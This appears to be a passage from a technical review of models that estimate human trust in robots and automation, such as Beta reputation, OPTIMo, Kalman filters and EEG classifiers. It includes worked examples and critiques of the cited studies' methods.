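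The Beta model can do worse than such a simple rule because it fits four parameters to all of a person's reports together instead of restarting from the latest one. Each new report only adjusts those parameters, so if the person's trust drops for a reason missing from the robot's record, the model can match the drop only by changing its estimate of how that person has responded to successes and failures all along.

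### Bayesians, oscillators and disbelievers

The predictions were much better for some participants than for others. Guo and Yang grouped people with a clustering algorithm, using two features: the model's error for each person, and the average logarithm of the person's trust, which singles out people whose ratings stay close to zero. They found three types:

- **Bayesian decision makers** change their trust in line with the drones' performance and settle down over time, so the model predicts them well.
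- **Oscillators** have trust that keeps swinging throughout the session.
- **Disbelievers** report low trust throughout. Four participants almost always gave very low ratings.

These labels are partly circular. Because the model's error is one of the two features, a "Bayesian decision maker" is largely a person whom the model fits, and finding a group of such people does not show that people reason in a Bayesian way. The oscillators also show a limit of the model. To fit a person whose trust changes strongly after early events, the model needs weights that are large compared with the starting totals. The totals then grow quickly and the distribution narrows, so the model cannot describe someone who responds strongly at first and still gives scattered ratings an hour later.

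*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) provides some evidence for the types from outside the model. It reports the same three groups in a different task, and the groups also differed on questionnaires. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups, and oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. A short questionnaire might therefore help identify a disbeliever early, though differences between group averages are not enough to classify an individual.

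### What two totals cannot represent

The model's trust estimate depends on how many successes and failures a person has seen, but not on when they happened. In the running example, ten failures at the start would lower trust to 0.10, and 90 successes would then raise it to 0.775. If the 90 successes came first, trust would rise to 0.98 and then fall to the same 0.775 after the ten failures. Lee and See's evidence that early experience has a lasting effect suggests that real people would end up at different levels of trust in the two cases.

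Changes in the machine's reliability cause more trouble. Guo and Yang assume constant reliability, and they name this as a limitation. Suppose that after those 100 tasks a faulty software update makes the machine fail every time. The model predicts that trust will stay above 0.5 until the 27th failure in a row. Few people would keep trusting the machine that long, so an estimator that relied on this prediction would miss the collapse of trust. The model's slow response helps during a stable hour in the laboratory, but it is a defect when the machine gets worse, or when it learns and improves.

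The model also assumes that every outcome is either a success or a failure and that the person learns it immediately. The household robot's wrong reminder violates the second assumption, because the person discovers the failure only at the surgery. The fixed weights are also a simplification, since in the picture-memory experiment how much a failure lowered trust depended on whether the participant's final choice was right.

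Outcomes with more than two levels are the easiest of these to add. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), a version for teams with several people and robots, multiplies $w_s$ by the share of correct detections in a session and $w_f$ by the share of incorrect ones. If a drone gets seven out of ten detections right, the model adds $0.7w_s$ to $\alpha$ and $0.3w_f$ to $\beta$.

### Updating within a task

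Even with partial successes, the estimate changes only when a task or session ends. A person who watches a robot arm swing too close to an obstacle may lose trust before the arm finishes moving. Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues therefore update the two totals at every timestep in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024). In their experiment, a robot arm carried a tile past an obstacle to a target in 20 timesteps.

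This requires a score for each moment of the movement. Dagdanov and colleagues had the human co-worker demonstrate the task by moving the arm, then trained a neural network on those demonstrations to produce the score, so they did not have to decide by hand how much speed, clearance and distance to the target should each count. The network takes the arm's distances to the obstacle, the ground and the target, along with the arm's next movement, and outputs a reward $r$ between −1 and 1.

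They trained the network by maximum entropy optimization, which treats a whole movement $\xi$ as more probable the higher its average reward $R(\xi)$:

$$p(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

A movement with an average reward of 0.8 is thus $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, times as probable as one with an average of −0.2. Training adjusts the network to make the human demonstrations as probable as possible. $Z$ sums $e^{R}$ over all possible movements, so raising every reward equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. To make the demonstrations more probable, training has to raise their rewards relative to those of the alternatives.

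Nobody can list all possible movements, so the program estimates $Z$ from a sample of the robot's own movements. Meanwhile, the robot learns the task by imitating the same demonstrations. Its early attempts are deliberately erratic, which gives the reward network bad movements to compare with the good ones. After training, the network stays fixed and is used only to score the robot.

The score therefore measures how closely the robot's movements match the person's demonstrations. Dagdanov and colleagues argue that this is a good basis for trust because the demonstrations reveal what the person expects. But a robot that found a safer route than the demonstrated one could receive a lower score.

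A timestep counts as a success if its reward exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$ and as a failure otherwise. A success adds $\omega_s r$ to $\alpha$, and a failure adds $\omega_f e^{|r|}$ to $\beta$. The fitted weights were 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure, and Dagdanov and colleagues interpret the difference as consistent with earlier findings that failures affect trust more than successes do. The formulas make this imbalance much larger than the weights alone would. A successful step with a reward of 0.5 adds 1.9 to $\alpha$, while a failed step with a reward of −0.5 adds 7.5 to $\beta$.

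The extension also includes a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which should make old experience fade and so address the slow response to a machine that changes. The published equation for the amount carried forward is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i \alpha_{n-i-1}$$

and $\beta$ has a matching one. But each earlier $\alpha$ is already a running total, so adding them up counts old experience repeatedly. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ starts at 1, then with no new successes it goes to 1, 1.5 and 2.25 over the next three updates. Taken literally, the equation makes old experience grow. This may be a slip in the notation.

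Dagdanov and colleagues tested the method on one participant, a 25-year-old man with technical experience with robots. After each run he rated his trust on a seven-point scale, and they converted the ratings to percentages. They fitted the parameters to one series of runs, held them fixed, and compared the estimates with his ratings at the end of five further runs. They also fitted their own implementation of Guo and Yang's binary model. The errors are in percentage points.

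| Run | Reported trust | Error of the binary model | Error of the timestep model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate distrust (30%) | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Moderate distrust (30%) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | High distrust (10%) | 19.2 | 8.9 |
| 4 | High distrust (10%) | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | High distrust (10%) | 18.2 | 0.2 |

The binary model was closer in the first two runs, in which the robot delivered the tile. In the third run the robot failed and the participant's trust dropped by 20 points, but the binary estimate stayed at about 29% and barely moved afterward. The timestep model followed the drop, though it needed two more runs to catch up fully. The binary model was at a disadvantage because its parameters stayed fixed in this test, while Guo and Yang designed it to refit them after every new report. The result shows that the method can work, but one participant and five runs are too few to show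 that it usually does.

The estimates within each run are even less certain. In the first run, the estimate started at 16%, fell below 10% by the tenth timestep and rose to 21% by the end. In the second, it dipped while the arm was approaching the obstacle too fast. These changes are plausible, and a robot could respond to a dip by slowing down before the person lost more trust. But the participant rated his trust only after each run, so no measurement confirms that his trust dipped while the arm was moving.

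## Inferring trust from what people do

Only a new trust report can correct the Beta model's predictions, but people's behaviour can correct an estimate far more often. A supervisor taking over the controls, a user accepting a suggestion and a driver looking away from the road all give some evidence of how much they trust the machine.

Taking over from an automated system usually suggests low trust, and accepting its advice usually suggests high trust. Response times are harder to interpret. A person who hesitates before accepting a suggestion may be checking it because she doubts it, but a driver who reacts slowly to a takeover request may have stopped watching the road because she trusts the car. Behavior also depends on the kind of error the system makes. After false alarms, people tend to respond late to alerts or ignore them, while after missed alarms they tend to watch their surroundings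 more.

### One filtering step

Suppose there are only two levels of trust, high and low, and an estimator gives each a probability of 0.5. The robot then fails. According to the transition model, a person with high trust keeps it after a failure with probability 0.7, and a person with low trust moves to high trust with probability 0.05. The new belief in high trust is the sum of these two routes:

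$$P(\text{high}) = 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.375$$

The person then intervenes. The observation model puts the probability of an intervention at 0.2 under high trust and 0.7 under low trust, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{intervention}) = \frac{0.375 \times 0.2}{0.375 \times 0.2 + 0.625 \times 0.7} \approx 0.15$$

Leaving the robot alone would also have been evidence. The probabilities of doing so are 0.8 and 0.3, so the belief would have risen from 0.375 to about 0.62, higher than before the failure. But that inference would be valid only if the person had noticed the failure and was free to act.

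The program uses other signals in the same way. Suppose the person took over within two seconds. Among people who take over, 60% of those with low trust might react that fast, because they are watching closely, but only 30% of those with high trust. The odds of high trust then halve, and the belief falls from 0.15 to about 0.08. The program starts from this belief at the next event and can discard everything else.

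### OPTIMo

OPTIMo, the 2015 model by Xu and Dudek that Guo and Yang tested without its behavioural data, applies these two steps to a continuous level of trust. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes it in full. In the task, a program steers a simulated drone along a boundary in the landscape, such as a road or a coastline, using the drone's camera. A human supervisor watches the camera picture and can take over at any moment by pushing a gamepad stick.

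Xu divides the session into short windows, usually of three seconds, and gives the model up to five inputs for each:

| Symbol | Input |
|---|---|
| $p_k$ | Share of camera frames in which the program found a boundary |
| $i_k$ | 1 if the supervisor steered at any point in the window, otherwise 0 |
| $e_k$ | 1 if the task had just switched to a new boundary, otherwise 0 |
| $c_k$ | A button press for trust gained, lost or unchanged |
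| $f_k$ | A trust rating from 0 to 1, given after a session |

OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables that repeats at every time step. Arrows run from each variable to the ones it influences, and each influenced variable has a rule that gives its probability based on the variables that influence it. Performance influences trust, and trust influences interventions, button presses and ratings.

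The transition model moves trust by an amount that depends on current performance and on whether performance has just changed:

$$\mu_k = T_{k-1} + \omega_b + \omega_p\, p_k + \omega_d\,(p_k - p_{k-1})$$

The new trust $T_k$ follows a normal distribution around $\mu_k$, cut off at 0 and 1. The rule for interventions is

$$P(i_k = 1) = S\big(v_b + v_t T_k + v_d\,(T_k - T_{k-1}) + v_e e_k\big), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

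where $S$ turns any number into a probability. The rule allows four explanations for an intervention: a personal habit of steering by hand, low trust, a recent drop in trust, and a change of task. Button presses depend on the latest change in trust, with an allowance for errors, because people in pilot runs often pressed the wrong button when the program prompted them. Ratings scatter around the hidden trust with a standard deviation of 0.1.

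The program stores its estimate of the supervisor's trust as a histogram with 300 bars. In each window it shifts and spreads the bars according to the drone's performance, then lowers those that poorly match what the supervisor did. The histogram can have two peaks, for example when the drone keeps failing while the supervisor keeps reporting gains in trust. Its highest point can jump suddenly from one peak to the other, so Xu recommends following the mean of the distribution instead.

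### One supervisor's numbers

Xu trains a separate copy of the model for each person. Training alternates between using the current weights to estimate how the person's trust changed over time and adjusting the weights to fit that estimate better. During training, the program can use later data to revise its estimate of an earlier moment (smoothing), but in live use it has only the data up to the current moment (filtering). The initial belief is uniform because participants found it hard to say how much they trusted a robot they had never used.

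For one participant, the fitted transition weights were −0.0089 for $\omega_b$, 0.0153 for $\omega_p$ and 0.0029 for $\omega_d$. Trust therefore rises by 0.0064 in a window where the drone performs well, falls by 0.0118 when it first fails, and falls by 0.0089 in each further window of failure.

Dagdanov and colleagues object that dynamic Bayesian networks do not mathematically explain how trust settles with repeated use. The objection applies to OPTIMo, which changes predicted trust in steps of the same size however much experience the person has. With these weights, a drone that finds the boundary in more than about 58% of frames would eventually raise predicted trust to the top of the scale. If the drone never failed, predicted trust would climb from 0.5 to 1 in about four minutes. Only the supervisor's interventions and reports could keep the estimate lower.

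The same participant's intervention weights were 131.2 for habit, −157.1 for the level of trust, −9,887 for its change and 83.84 for a switch of task. Together with Xu's setting for the random variation in trust, a standard deviation of 0.005 per window, they imply these chances of an intervention in a window without a switch:

| Drone's performance | Trust near 0.3 | Trust near 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
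| Working well | 66% | 7% |
| Has just failed | Almost 100% | 98% |

When the drone is working well, this supervisor is almost ten times as likely to intervene at the lower level of trust, so an intervention is strong evidence of lower trust. After a failure, the supervisor nearly always takes over regardless of trust, so an intervention is almost no evidence either way. An estimator that treated every intervention as equally informative would misjudge this supervisor's trust. However, the weights are extreme and come from only five short sessions, so the true difference between the two situations may be smaller.

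### The test on 21 roboticists

Xu collected the data from 21 robotics researchers, most of them graduate students, at a field-robotics meeting in April 2014. They averaged four years' experience programming mobile robots. After practice, each supervised the drone for ten short sessions in a fixed order: a highway, a forest path, a coastline and two stretches of a fjord, then the same five again. The gamepad vibrated every five to ten seconds to prompt them to report any change in trust, and they rated their trust after each session.

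Xu used the first five sessions for training and the last five to test how well OPTIMo predicted the withheld ratings. Xu compared OPTIMo with a model of Lee and Moray's type and with a regression that predicts how trust changes over a session. The regression came from an earlier user study, which *Towards Modeling Real-Time Trust in Asymmetric Human–Robot Collaborations* (Xu and Dudek, 2016) also describes. In that study, trust depended on the properties of the drone's failures and strongly on the user's personality.

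| Model | Fitted to | Average RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, 150-second windows | Each person | 0.12 |
| Lee and Moray's type, with an extra performance measure | Everyone together | 0.14 |
| OPTIMo, three-second windows | Each person | 0.16 |
| Regression on changes | Everyone together | 0.19 |
| Lee and Moray's type, with an extra performance measure | Each person | 0.27 |
| Lee and Moray's type | Each person | 0.32 |
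| Regression on changes | Each person | 0.76 |

The personal versions of the rival models did badly partly because each had only five trust ratings to learn from, while OPTIMo also learned from the interventions and button presses, an advantage of its design. But the comparison doesn't show that OPTIMo's equations are much better, because a simple linear model fitted to everyone's data came within 0.02 of the best result. That model did use how often the boundary was completely out of view, a performance measure that a drone would not normally have in live use.

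It is also unclear how much the interventions contributed. When OPTIMo predicted a test rating, it still had the supervisor's button presses from the test sessions, which are also trust reports. Xu compared OPTIMo with a method from Desai and Yanco that uses only the button presses, adding one for every "gained" and subtracting one for every "lost". Its totals correlated significantly with the ratings of 8 of the 21 participants, against 7 for either version of OPTIMo. With five ratings per person, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to pass the 10% significance threshold Xu used, and about two people would pass by chance. Xu did not include a version of OPTIMo without the button presses, which would have tested how well behaviour can replace reports.

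The repeated routes also make the test easier. A supervisor who had watched the drone struggle along the fjord then watched it fly the same route again, so the results do not show how a trained model would perform on an unfamiliar route.

### Accepting or rejecting advice

When a robot only gives advice, the observed behaviour is whether the person takes it. A hidden Markov model suits this case. It is the two-level model from the filtering example, with acceptances and rejections in place of interventions.

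A modeller can fit this model without trust reports. The program starts with guesses for all the probabilities and uses them to work out how likely the person was to be at each trust level after each suggestion. It then re-estimates the probabilities as weighted counts, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing. Suppose the weights for high trust add up to 60 over 100 suggestions, and 48 of that total comes from suggestions the person accepted. The new estimate of the chance of acceptance under high trust is 48/60, or 0.8. If trust moves differently after good and bad advice, the model has seven probabilities: four for the transitions, two for acceptance and one for the starting level.

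The program finds the two hidden levels that best explain the runs of acceptances and rejections, but these levels may reflect something other than trust, such as time pressure.

Jin Xu's 2022 dissertation, *Human-Robot Trust in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, studied people who had little time to decide whether to follow a robot's advice, in a problem-solving task and a simulated drive. Its model of what it calls behavior-based trust could predict whether people would take the advice, but it performed worse when the robot made mistakes. That is a serious weakness, because accurate trust estimates matter most after a mistake. One possible cause is a shortage of data. If a robot is wrong on 5 of 50 suggestions, the modeller has only five chances per person to see how trust responds to an error.

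### Learning from a swarm operator's commands

Performance-driven models assume that people can see how well the machine is doing. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that operators directing a swarm (a group of robots that move together) in a remote search could not clearly perceive its task performance, so they based their decisions on its physical characteristics.

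Nam and colleagues therefore describe trust with a Markov decision process, a model in which actions lead from one state to another and each state carries a reward. Here, the state includes the swarm's physical features. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the actions that yield the most of a known reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's recorded actions and infers a reward that would make them good choices. For example, if an operator gives a new command whenever the swarm spreads out but not while it stays compact, a higher reward for compact states would explain the commands. The program uses the learned behaviour to predict the operator's trust from the swarm's features.

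The method needs very little data, since Nam and colleagues learned an operator's behaviour from a single demonstration. But many rewards can explain the same commands. For example, a reward that is equal in every state makes all commands equally good, so it fits any data, and the algorithm needs a further principle to rule it out.

*Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared three levels of autonomy in a task where a swarm forages for targets. In the manual mode, the operator chose the swarm's headings. In the mixed mode, control passed between the operator and the swarm when performance declined, and in the autonomous mode the swarm steered itself. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2020) developed a version of the trust model for each level. These versions reduced prediction error relative to an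 existing model by up to 39.6% in the manual mode, 36.5% in the mixed mode and 28.8% in the autonomous mode.

*A Kalman estimation model of human trust in supervisory control* later applied a Kalman filter to data from the 2018 experiment. The model combines the operator's advance expectations of the swarm with corrections from feedback, and the paper reports better results than with either inverse reinforcement learning or dynamic Bayesian networks.

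### A Kalman filter for drivers

A Kalman filter carries out the two filtering steps for a continuous quantity when the rules are linear and the random variation is normally distributed. The belief is then also a normal distribution, so the program stores only a mean and a variance. Researchers at the University of Michigan used a Kalman filter to estimate drivers' trust in a simulated self-driving car that sometimes prompts the driver to take over.

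Their transition model updates trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, each time the car's collision warning system gives a true alarm ($L$), gives a false alarm ($F$) or misses an obstacle ($M$):

$$T_{k+1} = aT_k + b_L L_k + b_F F_k + b_M M_k + u_k$$

The observation model links trust to three kinds of behaviour between one event and the next: the share of time the driver looks at a side task, the share of time the automation is on, and the points per second that the driver earns on the side task. Each is a multiple of trust plus noise:

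$$y_k = cT_k + w_k$$

The filter corrects its prediction in proportion to the gap between observed and expected behaviour. If $V$ is the variance of the belief and $R$ the variance of the noise, then for one signal

$$\hat{T}_{\text{new}} = \hat{T} + K(y - c\hat{T}), \qquad K = \frac{Vc}{c^2V + R}$$

Suppose the filter predicts trust of 60 with a standard deviation of 10, so $V$ is 100. If $c$ is 0.01, a driver whose trust is 60 should look at the side task 60% of the time. If the noise in this behaviour has a standard deviation of 0.2, $R$ is 0.04 and $K$ is 20. The driver looks at the side task 80% of the time, which is 0.2 more than predicted, so the estimate rises by 20 × 0.2, or 4 points, to 64. Noisier behaviour would give a smaller correction.

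In the experiment, 80 people each drove two routes, one straight and one curvy, with 12 events per route. For a quarter of the drivers, all the alarms were true. For the others, four of the 12 events were false alarms, misses or a mixture of the two. In the side task, drivers earned a point for each letter Q they found among many Os. They could do this task only while the car drove itself, and they lost five points whenever they failed to take over and the emergency brake came on.

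After every event, the drivers stopped the car and reported how their trust had changed, on a five-option scale from a significant decrease to a significant increase. To reconstruct how trust changed along each route, the researchers worked backwards from a questionnaire at the end, counting each step on the scale as three points. They then fitted the model to 76 drivers and tested it on the other four, one from each error condition.

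The RMSE stayed below 10 points for one of the four drivers and below 20 for the other three. The estimates usually moved closer to the reports over successive events, although 12 events were not enough for one driver. A single event could change the reconstructed trust by at most six points, so errors in this range are too large to show that the filter follows individual changes. The filter seems able to estimate a driver's general level of trust from behaviour, but a sample of four drivers is very small.

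The model treats the three signals as independent once trust is known, but the rules of the task tie them together. A driver who switches the automation off must also stop the side task, and so stops earning points. In the worked example, three independent signals that all indicated trust of 80 would raise the estimate to about 69. If they were one signal measured three times, the correct estimate would still be 64.

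The model also treats behaviour as independent of the type of event. But after a true alarm or a miss, the driver has to steer around an obstacle by hand, which takes time away from the automation and the side task. After a false alarm there is no obstacle. This could explain why one test driver used the automation more, looked at the side task more and scored better on it after a false alarm, despite reporting less trust. The filter raised its estimate of that driver's trust.

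### The same act from different causes

A supervisor may take over because she distrusts the robot, because this stretch of coastline would be hard for any robot, because she is sure she steers better, or because she is bored. If different combinations of these causes predict exactly the same behaviour, researchers cannot tell them apart by collecting more data of the same kind, which statisticians call an identification problem.

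In OPTIMo's rule for interventions, trust enters as $131.2 - 157.1\,T_k$ for the participant above. If every value of $T_k$ were 0.1 higher and the habit weight were 146.9 instead of 131.2, the predicted interventions would be identical. Interventions alone therefore cannot distinguish a trusting person who likes to steer from a less trusting person who doesn't. The model can tell these two cases apart only because the participant also rated their trust during training.

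This problem seems to matter in practice. When participants in Xu's study repeated the same routes, they intervened about as often as before, but their trust ratings changed significantly. An estimator that relied only on how often people intervened would have missed the change. Across sessions, participants who intervened more gave lower ratings, and interventions predicted ratings better than the drone's own record of failures did. But a difficult route could cause both the interventions and the low ratings.

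Sometimes an intervention even indicates high trust. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey and colleagues, 2017) extends OPTIMo to a team of robots that plan cautious routes around obstacles by themselves. When a person trusts a robot enough, the system suggests that the person plan a shorter but riskier route for it by hand. An estimator trained on Xu's drone supervisors would count this manual control as a sign of distrust.

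What an action shows about trust also depends on the stakes. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a table-clearing robot chooses its actions partly from its estimate of a person's trust, and moves plastic bottles before it tries a wine glass. When a robot without this strategy started with the glass, a person with low initial trust intervened. Someone who lets the robot carry three bottles and then stops it at the glass has not necessarily lost trust.

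Several models include at least one such cause:

| Model | Behaviour it uses or predicts | Causes included besides trust |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo | Interventions | Personal habit, change of task |
| *When To Seek Help* | Interventions | Complexity of the task |
| Wang and colleagues | Consent to manual planning | Whether the person is busy |
| Gao and Lee | Switches between automatic and manual control | Self-confidence |
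| Kalman filter for drivers | Gaze, use of automation, side-task score | A fixed offset for each person |
| Basic hidden Markov model | Accepted and rejected advice | None |

In *When To Seek Help* (2024), people are more likely to intervene when their trust is low, particularly in complex tasks. A model can also include self-confidence as a second hidden state. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) cites a model that couples it with trust.

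Each cause added to the observation model increases the data needed to estimate it. With two levels of trust, the model has two intervention probabilities. If cases can also be easy or hard, it has four. Adding two levels of self-confidence makes eight, and distinguishing bored people from alert ones makes 16. Estimating one probability near 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 64 observations, so estimating all 16 probabilities would take about 1,000, even if every combination came up equally often and the modeller could observe trust directly.

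OPTIMo's formula needs less data because each new cause requires only one more weight. This relies on the assumption that a cause adds the same amount inside the formula whatever the other causes are. If low trust matters more in complex tasks, as *When To Seek Help* reports, the formula may need another weight for the combination of low trust and task complexity.

A cause that stays constant for each person, such as a habit of steering by hand, is the easiest to separate from trust, because a few trust reports are enough to estimate its effect. Difficulty is harder to separate, even when the machine can measure it. Hard cases cause failures, which lower trust, so difficulty and low trust tend to occur together in ordinary use. A designer can partly separate them in training by mixing easy and hard cases in random order, so that some hard cases come while trust is still high and some easy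 ones come just after a failure.

None of the models in the table includes boredom. In Xu's experiment, participants' scores grew at only a tenth of the normal rate while they steered by hand, which discouraged them from taking over out of boredom. Supervisors in ordinary work have no such score, so a model trained on the experiment's data could misclassify their boredom as distrust.

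## Inferring trust from gaze and physiology

When a supervisor watches a drone without touching the controls, an estimator has little behaviour to work with, but sensors can still record her gaze, heart rate and sweating. Researchers hope to use these signals to track trust between actions or trust reports. Each signal needs an observation model, as interventions do, and each has causes other than trust.

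### What the sensors measure

| Signal | What it measures | Possible link to trust | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain, from electrodes on the scalp | Vigilance while judging the machine's output | Mental effort, drowsiness, blinks, muscle movement |
| Skin conductance | Sweat, usually on the fingers, which increases with arousal | Unease about what the machine will do | Stress, effort, surprise, room temperature |
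| Heart rate | Timing of heartbeats | Stress when the machine may fail | Effort, breathing, movement |
| Near-infrared imaging | Oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface | Extra mental work spent checking the machine | Any difficult task |
| Eye tracking | Where a person looks and for how long | Closer monitoring of a machine the person doubts | Task demands, screen layout |

EEG changes within a fraction of a second, while skin conductance and blood oxygen take seconds to rise and fall. If a machine gives advice every few seconds, the slower responses to one piece of advice can overlap with the responses to the next.

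Early EEG studies of trust, some using coin-toss games, averaged the brain's response to the same event over many trials to cancel out unrelated activity. Averaging doesn't suit live estimation, because the estimate is needed before an event has been repeated dozens of times, and it is often unclear which event to time the response from. Later researchers have therefore trained programs to classify short stretches of the signal.

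### From raw signals to a trust estimate

Two Purdue University studies, *Real-Time Sensing of Trust in Human-Machine Interactions* (Hu, Akash and colleagues, 2016) and *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (Akash, Hu and colleagues, 2018), used the same task. Participants imagined driving a car with an obstacle sensor. On each of 100 trials, the screen showed "obstacle detected" or "clear road", the participant chose "trust" or "distrust", and the screen then showed whether that choice was correct.

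In reliable trials the sensor was always right, and in faulty trials it was right half the time. One group had 20 reliable trials followed by 20 faulty ones, and the other group had the faulty ones first. In the last 60 trials the sensor switched pseudo-randomly between the two modes.

The 2018 study went through these steps:

1. Record the signals. The researchers sampled EEG 256 times a second at nine places on the scalp, and skin conductance 52 times a second on two fingers.
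2. Remove artefacts, which are disturbances from blinks, muscles or loose electrodes. The researchers used the headset's automatic cleaning, discarded two electrodes contaminated by eye movements, and excluded participants with abnormal recordings, which left 45 of 48.
3. Cut the recording into windows. Each window lasted one second and overlapped the next by half. The researchers kept only windows between the sensor's report and the participant's choice, about 129 per person, and used only the first 40 trials.
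4. Compute features, which are numbers that summarise a window. There were 147 from EEG, such as the strength of activity in a frequency band or the correlation between two electrodes, and two from the fast-changing part of skin conductance.
5. Label each window. Windows from reliable trials counted as trust and windows from faulty trials as distrust.
6. Train a classifier, a program that learns to predict the label from the features.
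7. Test it on windows withheld from training. The researchers divided each person's windows at random into five sets and predicted each set from the other four.

Their classifier, quadratic discriminant analysis, fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and then applies Bayes' rule. For a window with features $x$,

$$P(\text{trust} \mid x) = \frac{\pi_T\, N(x; \mu_T, \Sigma_T)}{\pi_T\, N(x; \mu_T, \Sigma_T) + \pi_D\, N(x; \mu_D, \Sigma_D)}$$

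Here $\pi_T$ and $\pi_D$ are the shares of trust and distrust windows in the training data. For each class, the $\mu$ term gives the average feature values, and the $\Sigma$ term describes how the features vary and move together. Suppose the only feature is skin conductance, which averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1 in trust windows and 4 with a standard deviation of 2 in distrust windows. If both classes are equally common, a value of 4 gives a trust probability of 0.21.

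Akash and colleagues smoothed these probabilities with a median over 15 windows to prevent sudden jumps. Each trial supplied about three windows, so the median spanned almost five trials. The smoothed estimate would therefore be slow to show a sudden loss of trust.

### General and individual classifiers

Akash and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among the 149 features. For the general set, they chose features that worked well across 33 participants, 11 from EEG and one from skin conductance, and then tested them on the other 12 participants. For the individual sets, they repeated the search for each of the 45 people, averaging just over four features per person.

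| Feature set | People | Accuracy | Trust windows classified correctly | Distrust windows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, people used to choose it | 33 | 70.5% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
| General, other people | 12 | 73.1% | 65.4% | 79.5% |
| Individual | 45 | 78.6% | 72.8% | 82.6% |

The general feature set averaged 71.2% accuracy across all 45 people. With individual feature sets, accuracy ranged from 61.6% for one person to 100% for others. *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* (2020), a review of this work, argues that a single list of EEG features is unlikely to suit everyone because the informative features vary substantially between people.

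The general classifier used the same list of features for every participant, but the researchers trained a separate version on each person's labelled windows. A new user would also have to supply labelled windows, which in this design means completing 20 trials with a deliberately faulty sensor.

Judging from the table, roughly 55% to 60% of the windows came from faulty trials, probably because participants took longer to answer in those trials. A classifier that always answered "distrust" would be right about that often, and the general classifier is about 15 percentage points more accurate than this baseline.

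The 2016 study was smaller, with 23 of 31 participants left after exclusions. It used one window per trial and ten features, including how long the participant took to answer. Hu and colleagues had five kinds of classifier vote on each trial, and the vote was right on 71.6% of the first 40 trials. Accuracy for individual participants ranged from 43% to 97%. On all 100 trials, which include the phase with the switching sensor, average accuracy fell to 60.7%. Hu and colleagues think accuracy fell because participants' trust never settled in that phase.

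### Why random splits flatter a classifier

In the 2018 study, neighbouring windows share half a second of recording. A random split puts many windows in the test set and their neighbours in the training set, so the classifier is trained on half of the data in those test windows.

Drift in the signals is probably a bigger problem. The first 40 trials contain just one block of each kind. Over those trials a person may tire or start to sweat and the headset may shift, so the early windows can differ from the late ones even if trust stays the same. A classifier that only told the first block from the second would match the labels perfectly. Reversing the order for half of the participants doesn't help, because each person has a separate classifier. A classifier that relied on drift would also do worse once the sensor started switching back and forth, so the fall to 60.7% fits this explanation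 as well as it fits Hu and colleagues' explanation.

Akash and colleagues chose each person's features by how well those features classified that person's windows, then measured accuracy on the same windows. With 149 candidate features and only 129 windows, some features will match the labels by chance, which gives the individual feature sets a further advantage that would disappear on a new recording. The general set was tested on 12 people whose data were not used to choose it, so its 73.1% accuracy for them is a fairer figure than the 78.6% for the individual sets.

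The individual sets may also have done better because they were smaller. With 12 features, the classifier has to estimate 90 averages, variances and covariances for each class from about 50 training windows. With four features, it has to estimate only 14.

### Labels that leave out the person

The labels come from the sensor's reliability, not from the participant, so a more careful split would not fix them. Akash and colleagues checked their assumption with 581 people online, who on average chose "trust" in reliable trials and "distrust" in faulty ones. But this average does not show how much one participant trusted the sensor in a particular second.

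The participants in the laboratory pressed "trust" or "distrust" on every trial. The researchers labeled the trials by the sensor's reliability instead of these choices because they wanted to detect latent distrust, which a person feels but does not express. Labels based on reliability cannot identify it either. If someone stays suspicious of a flawless sensor, every trial in the reliable block is still labeled "trust", so a classifier that correctly detected the suspicion would score badly. This may have happened with one participant, for whom the general classifier was only 61% accurate and had trouble in the reliable block. Akash and colleagues suggest that this person may never have decided whether to trust the sensor.

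The labels also change too early, on the first trial of a new block, before the participant has any evidence that the sensor is different. Hu and colleagues found that people took about five trials to adapt to a change in the sensor, and counted ten of the first 40 trials as transitions. The output of a perfect trust estimator would therefore not match some of the labels.

Even a classifier that matched these labels perfectly might add little, because many systems already log successes and failures, and the Beta model predicts trust from that log without physiological sensors. A physiological estimator is worth using if it detects changes in trust that can't be predicted from the log, such as when a person's trust has fallen although the machine has worked well. Labels based on the machine's reliability can't be used to test whether an estimator detects such changes.

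The classifiers may have picked up differences other than trust between the two kinds of trial. People in the faulty block often saw the word "incorrect" and could not predict what would happen next. Each window ends before that trial's feedback, so it excludes the immediate reaction, but skin conductance could still be elevated from the previous trial. Hu and colleagues link the fast brain activity in their feature list to anxiety, excitation and vigilance. An earlier study by Khawaji and colleagues found that trust and mental workload each affected skin conductance during text chat.

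The general features may also reflect hand movement. Seven of the 12 involve one or both of the electrodes C3 and C4, which lie over areas that help control the hands, and the participants were about to choose between two responses. Akash and colleagues instead cite studies that connect these central areas with complex problems, anxiety and workload, which are also distinct from trust.

### Where people look

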